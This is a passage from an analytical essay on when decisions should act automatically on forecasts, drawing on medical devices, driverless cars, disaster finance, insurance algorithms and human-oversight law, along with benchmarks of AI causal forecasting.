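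Wang and colleagues find seven recurring flaws. For instance, one system used the cost of a patient's healthcare to measure how much care the patient needed, which underestimates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. Other systems give people no real way to contest a decision. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular one isn't harmful.

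The most important flaw here is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring might help only the first stay in college, but the prediction doesn't distinguish between them. Research that Wang and colleagues cite found that a simple reminder reduces missed court dates, so a defendant who is likely to miss one may not need to be detained. A high score from the Allegheny software predicts that the county will take a child into care, and it can make that outcome more likely by leading to closer scrutiny of the family.

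The best reply predates the attack. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought with one who wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs only the chance of rain, since an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. If π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, they split the effect of the action into two parts:

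dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the action's value given the outcome, and working it out requires a prediction of that outcome. The second part is the benefit of changing the outcome, and working that out requires knowledge of causes. An umbrella has only the first kind of value, because it keeps someone dry without affecting the rain. A rain dance is meant to bring rain, so any value it had would come from the second part. Shutting the chemical plant is like carrying an umbrella, while opening the dam's gate is closer to a rain dance, except that it does change the outcome.

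Their main real-world example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation does little good for someone who soon dies of another cause. Using records of 98,090 operations, they built a model to predict which patients would die between one and 12 months afterwards. About 24% of the riskiest tenth died in that period, compared with 4% of all patients. Giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would have avoided about 10,500 futile operations across Medicare, the public insurance programme. But about 38,500 people who survived the year would have had to wait.

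Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would lose an operation for each futile one avoided. They add that the model predicts death, not who benefits most from surgery, and that some patients might want to take the chance. The first objection leaves out the other people in pain who would get those operations. The second is stronger. Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipated it by checking signs of likely benefit, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk patients. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. Wang and colleagues accept that their objections are weaker if the model is used only to reallocate operations from the riskiest 1%.

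They also write that they have found no problem where the best intervention can be found without causal modelling. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the chemical plant is a counterexample, but their definition covers only decisions about individuals, who, unlike the sea, respond to how others treat them. Prediction can still be very valuable in such decisions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate that the algorithms they studied in criminal justice, medicine, education and regulation offered a "free lunch", though they still recommend more development and careful evaluation before wider use.

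### How well AI forecasters predict effects

Several AI forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The Institute is working on a new test.

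A good conditional forecast could still lead an agent to the wrong action. Alexander explains that a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue, so a win would predict a bad economy without causing it. One fix might be to ask for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances, such as whether the economy was already weak, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. This works like comparing stormy days with other stormy days, and it has the same weakness. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

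Causal forecasts are hard to test because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Institute plans to use Freeciv, the strategy game in which more capable models overestimated long-term growth. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and let both versions continue. Lee and colleagues did this by giving a country 500 gold in one pilot and changing its government to a republic in another. By the researchers' measure, all nine models showed a small average gain on the changed games, but the researchers describe these pilots as demonstrations, not a full test.

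A larger test, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gave worse results. It asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to predict the effects of changes to Freeciv games, such as adding money or altering a rival's attitude. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but were bad at predicting its size. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 1 and always predicting "no effect" scores 0, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the standard games. Those nine models' errors were, on average, at least 30% larger than if they had always predicted no effect.

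The models mostly overreacted, changing their forecasts as much after placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect on the game, as after real ones. This would be dangerous in an agent that compares many possible actions, because it would tend to choose actions whose benefits it had imagined (the optimizer's curse). Part of the models' problem may be unfamiliarity with the game. With tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13, while random variation limits even an ideal forecaster to about +0.39. The study doesn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, but it shows that good ordinary forecasts are weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of an action.

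### Letting conditional forecasts choose policy

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would rely entirely on conditional forecasts. Voters would decide what counts as success, and prediction markets would determine which policy is most likely to achieve it. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a smaller version, in which markets forecast a company's share price both if the board fires the chief executive and if it doesn't. Traders who bet on the share price under the option the board doesn't choose get their money back.

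The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices give the wrong kind of probability, because observing that something happened is different from making it happen. Suppose the shares will be worth $100 if the company is sound and $80 if it has a hidden problem, and firing the chief executive would add $5 in either case. If traders expect the board to fire the chief executive only after finding a problem, they will price the shares at $85 given a firing and $100 otherwise. A board that followed these prices would wrongly keep the chief executive.

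Letting the prices decide automatically would stop the board's private knowledge from distorting them, but it might not solve the problem. Traders could still expect the prices to favour firing mainly if bad news came out before the decision. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* earlier described an election in which a society using futarchy would make the wrong choice for a similar reason.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the difficulty. The board could announce a 5% chance that a coin toss will settle the matter, and refund all bets unless it does. The toss doesn't depend on the company's condition, so its result reveals nothing about hidden problems, and the two prices should differ by $5. This answers the objection in principle, but traders would get their money back 19 times out of 20, which gives them little reason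 to do careful research. The board would also occasionally have to choose the option with the lower price. A company might accept that, but a government could hardly decide at random whether to start a war.

An agent could use the same method with smaller expected losses by randomising only when its forecast is close to the threshold, where the two choices are about equally good on average. This would suit a shop deciding how many umbrellas to order. At the dam, even an effect as large as the example's fall from 50% to 20% would take about 80 storms to detect fairly reliably, and about 28 of them would end in floods. Without running that experiment, engineers can calculate how much water an open gate releases. No such calculation is available for most medical treatments or for firing a chief executive.

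## Where does automatic action on forecasts work?

Nobody can calculate a medical device's benefit from first principles, but doctors can measure it in randomised trials, which would be too slow or dangerous at a dam. They have tested several devices that act automatically on a patient's body, and one of those trials measured how long a device should wait before acting.

### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

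People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising too high. Too much insulin pushes it too low, which can cause confusion, seizures and occasionally death, sometimes during sleep. Many wear a pump that delivers a steady supply of insulin and a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes.

Some pumps act on a forecast. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in Medtronic's MiniMed 640G. Suppose a patient has set a low limit of 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre:

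1. The sensor sends the pump a new reading.
2. The software predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the reading is no higher than 140 and the prediction is no higher than 90, the pump stops the steady supply of insulin.
4. Unless the patient intervenes, the pump restarts within two hours.

Although the pump doesn't output a probability, stopping at a predicted glucose of 90, when the limit is 70, has much the same effect as using a low probability threshold, because the pump often stops when glucose would not have reached 70 anyway.

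Those false alarms do little harm. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* followed ten people through 52 automatic stops in which they took no sugar. The stops lasted 41 minutes on average, and none involved low glucose. In those long enough to measure, glucose rose by about 23 milligrams per decilitre.

That perfect record doesn't show that the pump prevented anything, because a prevented emergency looks like a false alarm, as with the dam's gate. Randomised trials get around this by comparing people whose pumps can stop with people whose pumps can't. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies, with 1,130 participants in total, of pumps that stop at low or predicted low glucose. Ten were randomised. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review of such pumps, concludes that trials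 of Medtronic's simpler version, which stops once glucose is already low, support its ability to reduce low glucose, though with slightly more high glucose. Manufacturers funded five of the 11 studies and gave equipment or other help to three more, but glucose readings leave less room for bias than a doctor's impression would.

A closed-loop pump also increases insulin when it predicts high glucose. This is more dangerous, because nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. In 2019, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of 168 people. Those with a closed-loop pump went from spending 61% of the time in the target glucose range to 71%, while the comparison group, who had a sensor and an ordinary pump, stayed at 59%. Most closed-loop pumps still rely on the patient to enter meals, because the sensor can't detect food before it is eaten.

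### How long should a defibrillator wait?

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart through a wire and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in the lower chambers. In the worst of these, the heart stops pumping, so the person passes out within seconds and can die within minutes. The device may first try pacing the heart with a burst of small, rapid pulses before giving a shock. It classifies the current rhythm rather than forecasting, but the rhythm matters because of what is likely to happen next.

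Fast rhythms from the upper chambers can look similar but are much less dangerous. Doctors knew that devices often treated these rhythms by mistake, but according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they used to think that devices had to respond quickly, at fairly low heart rates, to prevent sudden death.

The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) describes a trial, MADIT-RIT, that tested this belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings. The standard setting treated heart rates of 170 beats a minute or more almost immediately. The high-rate setting treated only rates of 200 or more, and the delayed setting waited up to a minute before treating.

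| | Standard | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | Never treats | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Had a mistaken treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had a mistaken shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Had a correct treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
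| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new settings cut mistaken treatment by at least three quarters. More surprisingly, they also cut correct treatment by more than half, yet patients fainted no more often and fewer died. Many of the rhythms that the standard devices correctly identified as dangerous would apparently have stopped by themselves, so a device can be wrong to treat a rhythm even after classifying it correctly.

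The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on treatment. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths with the standard setting, 16 with the high-rate setting and 21 with the delayed setting. The difference between standard and high-rate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but the difference between standard and delayed could be (p = 0.06). The reason fewer patients died is also unclear. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that the researchers suggested mistaken shocks had damaged hearts. The American College of Cardiology calls the results "hypothesis generating" and raises the possibility that pacing itself does harm, because mistaken shocks were rare in all three groups and most of the change was in pacing.

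A second randomised trial, ADVANCE III, supports waiting. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the trial compared devices that respond once 18 of 24 heartbeats are too fast with devices that require 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the latter wait at least nine seconds instead of about five and a half. The longer wait reduced mistaken shocks without causing more fainting.

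Doctors changed their practice as a result. Implanted defibrillators in Japan used to treat heart rates from 150–170 beats a minute, according to *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*. After the MADIT-RIT trial, the recommendation for rates from 170 was to wait 60 seconds before treating or only monitor.

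The delay worked because a minute's wait let the device check whether the rhythm had stopped. The delay also varied with the danger. At 250 beats a minute or more, when a person may have very little time, it was only 2.5 seconds. The trial included only patients who had never had one of these dangerous rhythms, so it doesn't show that the same wait is safe for someone who has already survived one.

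### Driverless cars on familiar and unfamiliar roads

A driverless car has to predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds and steer accordingly, with no time to ask a person. Waymo, a taxi company and the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had 58.

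These are Waymo's own figures, and they raise the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered about 50 million miles up to 2024. The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than them in Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different kind of crash and a longer period.

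This evidence is strong for ordinary city streets, but the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars made a series of mistakes in 2026. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Cars that run the same software can be expected to make similar mistakes, as these seven did in one day.

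Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. In June it updated the software, partly so that cars would slow down whenever they detected a possible construction zone. Slowing down does little harm, so even a low probability is enough to trigger it. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The repair didn't prevent further incidents. Potter reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in the other states that had them, so the pause covered all five areas listed in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations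 of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo's earlier recalls also involved situations that are uncommon in ordinary driving. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* mentions one recall for cars that drove into flooded roads and another over stopped school buses. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles provide little training for a row of cones that appeared an hour ago. Nobody could have approved each steering decision, but people still had a useful role in taking the whole fleet off a type of road.

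### Money released by a flood forecast

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster, so it tends to arrive late. Under "anticipatory action", they agree beforehand on a forecast that will release the money, on who will receive it, and on who will pay. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, evaluated a pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, which had two triggers:

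| | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the flood | 10 days | 5 days |
| Forecast required | More than a 50% chance of three days of flow at a level expected once in five years | Water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level |
| Date reached | 4 July | 11 July |
| What followed | Staff phoned families to check their details | The World Food Programme released the cash |

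The first trigger started cheap preparations while the forecast was still uncertain, and the second committed the money once the forecast was clearer. People did a lot of work between the two triggers, but none of them had to decide whether to respond to the flood.

The agency sent 23,434 poor households enough money for about two weeks' food, on average seven days before the flood peaked in their village. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, similar payments came 100 days after the peak. About 29% of the families who didn't get the money later recalled an adult going a whole day without eating. Families who did get it were 62% less likely to report this and 23% more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, but adults were not eating significantly better.

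The pilot wasn't a randomised trial. The agency paid through a single mobile-payment company, and the comparison families came from the same lists but had no working account with that company. The two groups were similar in most respects the researchers could check, though slightly more of the families who got the money had been to school. The main comparison is between cash and no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from sending the money early. Some of the benefit may have come from being warned, because an unexpected payment from an aid agency is also a sign that a flood is coming.

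If the flood had not come, each of these very poor families would have had an extra two weeks' food money. The fund would have had less for the next flood, but this seems less harmful than most false alarms.

### The wrong maize in Malawi

Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season. The insurer, African Risk Capacity, belongs to a group that the African Union set up. It would pay up to $30 million if a computer model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people. The model used satellite rainfall data to work out whether the maize had received enough water, and then estimated how many people any shortage had affected.

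A severe drought followed, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. The government and UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food. The model's figure was 20,594, so the insurance paid nothing.

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, explains that the model failed because the insurer and the government had agreed to assume that farmers grew local maize, which takes 120–140 days to mature. Researchers at a Malawian university found that about 60% of the maize was a hybrid that matures in 90 days. Later rain can partly make up for a dry spell in local maize, but the hybrid has less time to recover. With the right maize in the model, the estimated number of people affected rose to about two million.

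African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payment of about $8.1 million that November, and the money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency began. KUTV's *Malawi to receive USD 8 Million Insurance Payout from African Risk Capacity* quotes the chair of the insurer's board, who concluded that the data countries supply need closer checking. Reeves, writing for ActionAid, a charity opposed to this kind of insurance, thinks the model was also at fault. It left out rising food prices and the effects of the previous year's bad harvest, and even its corrected figure was less than a third of the official estimate.

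There was also no agreed way to question the result. Insurers have a reason to avoid one, because nobody could set a fair price if every government could argue for a payment after a dry year. But a review could have been limited to checking facts that went into the model, such as the type of maize in the fields, which any farmer could have identified.

Malawi did not renew the policy the following year. It later bought drought insurance again, and this time the system worked better. Associated Press' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024) reports a payment in August 2024, after another drought linked to El Niño.

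### What the successes had in common

People who favour automatic action often list conditions for it: many past cases, fast feedback, a limited or reversible action, known harm from both needless action and failure to act, too little time for a person to decide, and a backup if the system fails. None of the successful systems clearly met all six.

| System | Similar past cases | When a mistake shows | What the typical mistake does |
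|---|---|---|---|
| Pump that stops insulin | Very many | Within hours | Raises glucose for a while |
| Defibrillator | Very many | Only in a trial, if the treatment was unnecessary | Gives pacing or a shock for nothing |
| Driverless car in a city | Very many | At once, if it crashes | Can injure or kill |
| Driverless car at a freeway closure | Few | At once, if somebody notices | Can injure or kill |
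| Flood cash in Bangladesh | Few | Within days | Pays a poor family too soon |
| Drought insurance in Malawi | Few | After the harvest | Leaves hungry people without help |

Automatic action seems to work when there is either plenty of experience to learn from or little harm from mistakes, even without the other. The Bangladesh scheme was a pilot with few severe floods to learn from, but a mistaken payment did little damage. A car in city traffic can kill someone, but Waymo has extensive evidence about how often its cars crash there. The two clear failures, at freeway closures and in Malawi, had neither advantage.

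Fast feedback helps only if it shows whether the action was needed. Doctors could download a defibrillator's record and check whether it had identified the rhythm correctly, but for years this didn't show them that many treatments of correctly identified rhythms were unnecessary. They also thought they knew how harmful each kind of error was. They were right that missing a deadly rhythm was disastrous, but they seem to have underestimated the harm of treating too soon until a randomised trial revealed it.

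A lack of time is a reason to want automatic action, but it isn't evidence that automatic action will work. Petrov had only minutes, and automating a missile launch would still have been unsafe. For the pump, the defibrillator and the car, waiting for a person would usually mean not acting at all. Malawi's insurer had months, and people in the country already knew that the harvest had failed, so leaving them out of the decision saved no useful time.

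The fallback has to work when the system fails. An insulin pump restarts within two hours even if its sensor is wrong, and the patient can override it. A driverless car in trouble can usually pull over on a city street, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. Malawi's government had no fallback ready and had to look for other money while its people went hungry. Robodebt and MiDAS had plenty of past cases but no working fallback for the people they wrongly accused.

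### What general-purpose agents lack

An AI agent that can write e-mails, spend money and change software usually has few of these advantages. The pump can do only one thing, for at most two hours, whereas the agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed beforehand, so nobody can say what its worst mistake would be.

An agent's past cases are also less informative. One patient's low glucose at 3 a.m. is much like another's, but an agent might cancel a supplier's contract on Monday and set a price on Tuesday, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. Aggarwal's models behaved very differently from one set of questions to the next, which suggests that this is a real problem. Feedback may take months, for example on whether a new supplier is reliable. The harm from errors is often unknown too, because whoever gave the agent the job never said how bad each outcome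 would be.

Stopping may not be safe either. An agent that halts after cancelling a supplier's contract and before signing a new one leaves the company with no supplier. The best argument for leaving people out of the pump's decisions is that those decisions can't wait. Most office decisions can wait an hour for a person, so that argument doesn't apply to them.

These conditions depend more on the job than on the AI model. Sorting failed software tests at Mozilla meets most of them, because there are thousands of similar failures, developers can undo a change, and each error takes up a known amount of their time. A language model limited to that job would be in a position more like the pump's. But narrowing the job doesn't always solve the problem. An agent that only operated a dam's gate would still have very few severe floods to learn from, and its mistakes could kill people.

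## Can human review or built-in delay do the same work?

An engineer who must approve each gate opening can protect the town from an inexperienced agent at the dam, but only if the engineer disagrees with the agent at the right times. Most of the bail judges failed by rejecting good advice too often, but a reviewer can also fail by accepting bad advice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's bad advice too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates it into two kinds of error. An engineer makes an error of commission by opening the gate on a false alert even though the river gauge reads low, and an error of omission by watching the river rise and doing nothing because no alert has come.

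*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
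|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These rates imply that the least experienced readers got about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right and the most experienced about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so review by the most experienced readers improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and review by the least experienced lowered it by about eight. But the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to a hospital using a real product.

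In another simulated study, correct AI advice made 223 health professionals much more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice led to less accurate decisions than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports the study, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Showing them the AI's reasons sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer.

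Trials of doctors using language models have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained very little from its good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a modest improvement in a later trial.

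The most reassuring result comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. The classifier did little better than chance, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. The test doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

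Even an attentive reviewer adds less as the system improves. Suppose a system is wrong in one case out of 1,000, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes but stops 1% of the correct decisions. Over 100,000 cases, the reviewer prevents 50 mistakes and blocks 999 good decisions. Review is then worthwhile only if a mistake does at least 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. A mistaken missile launch easily meets that condition, but most mistaken card payments don't.

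### A forecast of when to go home

A reviewer in an office also has a workload and a manager. The best-known dispute over how these affect reviews concerns nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with similar past patients. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, uses it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people.

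Patients and their families sued in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it, and knew it was inaccurate because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

In 2023, naviHealth had an internal target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, according to reporting by the news site STAT that Wendell Potter describes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target was an average over many patients, staff had more room in each case. But when one patient stayed five extra days, they would still have been under pressure to send others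 home early.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, in which care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other health professionals) can approve care but can't deny it. They use the forecast to plan the patient's discharge and help choose when to review whether the patient still needs the facility. If a coordinator can't establish that need, one of about 122 doctors decides, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on the forecast.

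Even if this is true, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. A patient reviewed on day 15 may lose it then, while an identical patient reviewed on day 25 gets ten more days of coverage before the review.

The 90% figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it may not reflect the error rate across all denials. Potter reports the complaint's estimate that about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no independent check on the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be high, and a company that learned only from appeals would not find out.

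Senate investigators have established less than the plaintiffs allege. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of advance requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. A company committee approved software that still required a doctor or nurse to verify the evidence, after hearing that it had saved six to ten minutes per review in tests. The investigators did not show that software caused the higher refusal rate.

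In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a government finding that the company reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. Those refusals came before a stay began, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when a stay should end.

No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that survived depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left that question for later but required the company to hand over records of how its internal AI review board had overseen the program.

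On 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the latest available entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). Under the earlier schedule in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

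A promise that physicians will decide doesn't set a minimum time for each decision. Potter mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, denied claims in batches at about one per second. If that is true, Cigna could have kept such a promise even though its doctors had almost no time to review each claim.

### Does required oversight make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, for reasons the mammogram experiment illustrates, and that a promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. The algorithm's flaws remain, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can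 blame the front-line worker who approved the decision.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Human review does work when reviewers have enough time, information that the system lacks, and the authority to overrule it. The Allegheny hotline workers, for example, could see county records and sent fewer of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation. But an agency still has to show that its reviewers meet those conditions, which is much of what Green wants.

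An organization can test its reviewers inexpensively by planting errors for them to catch. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans and record whether the screeners notice. An insurer could do the same with deliberately wrong forecasts, provided it corrected them before they affected a patient. If a reviewer catches almost none of the planted errors, the review provides little protection. The insurer could also ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the forecast, which takes longer but prevents them from simply agreeing with it.

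### What the law counts as a human decision

European data protection law comes closest to addressing the problem of reviewers who merely confirm an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions when a contract requires such processing, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

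In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the GDPR's limits on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee at the end. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

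The judgment doesn't specify when a bank draws too strongly on a score. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases clearly draws strongly on it, but one that follows it in 80% might simply have a good score and careful staff. Under European regulators' guidance, oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber and found that its staff had little more than a symbolic role in dismissing some drivers. Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to operating a flood gate.

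Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit, hiring and policing, to build them so that a person can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

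The AI Act requires that a person can override the system, but it sets no standard for how often they should catch its errors. If an overseer approves 10,000 forecasts in a row, they might be negligent, or the system might have been right every time. The strictest requirement in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features. In most cases, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps less if both people trust the system for the same reason.

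For nuclear weapons, the rules on human control are policy statements. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections.

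The American wording is broader than the joint statement because it covers the information that goes to the president as well as the decision. But a president who had six minutes to confirm an AI system's warning would arguably satisfy both, as would an officer in Petrov's position who passed on every alarm. The statements rule out a machine that launches by itself, which is important, but they don't ensure that the person has any independent reason to believe the warning.

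### Rules and margins outside the model

Some checks don't depend on a person's attention. The simplest is a rule in ordinary software that blocks an agent's action unless the agent's stated confidence is high enough. When Wang and colleagues applied such a rule to ten models in tests with high penalties for mistakes, every model's score improved.

The rule also blocks good actions. Suppose a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct action does good, so the rule requires 91% confidence. If an agent is 90% confident in each of 100 actions and that confidence is accurate, the rule blocks 90 correct actions to prevent ten mistakes. Blocking all 100 is only slightly better than allowing them, and somebody still has to deal with those cases. The rule also lets through every mistake the agent makes with 99% confidence.

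A safety margin works like Rothblum and Yona's adjusted threshold. The chemical plant's managers might shut it down whenever the forecast passes 1% instead of 2%. On days when the forecast is 1.5%, a shutdown wastes $250,000 on average if the forecast is accurate, but saves $500,000 on average if the true chance is 3%. If those are the only two possibilities, the margin at least breaks even when the true chance is 3% on at least a third of such days.

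Kiyani and colleagues describe the downside of their cautious decision rule, which serves a similar purpose, as mild, but their test involved bicycles and housing. A margin of ordinary size would not catch the plant's most expensive error, a forecast of 1% when the true frequency is 30%.

At the dam, where either choice can kill people, the software would do better to call an engineer when two different kinds of forecast disagree than when a forecast is near the threshold. One forecast could come from a language model, for example, and the other from a physical model of the river. If the forecasts are roughly right, the two choices are about equally good near the threshold, so an engineer who reviewed every such case would spend the night on the decisions that matter least.

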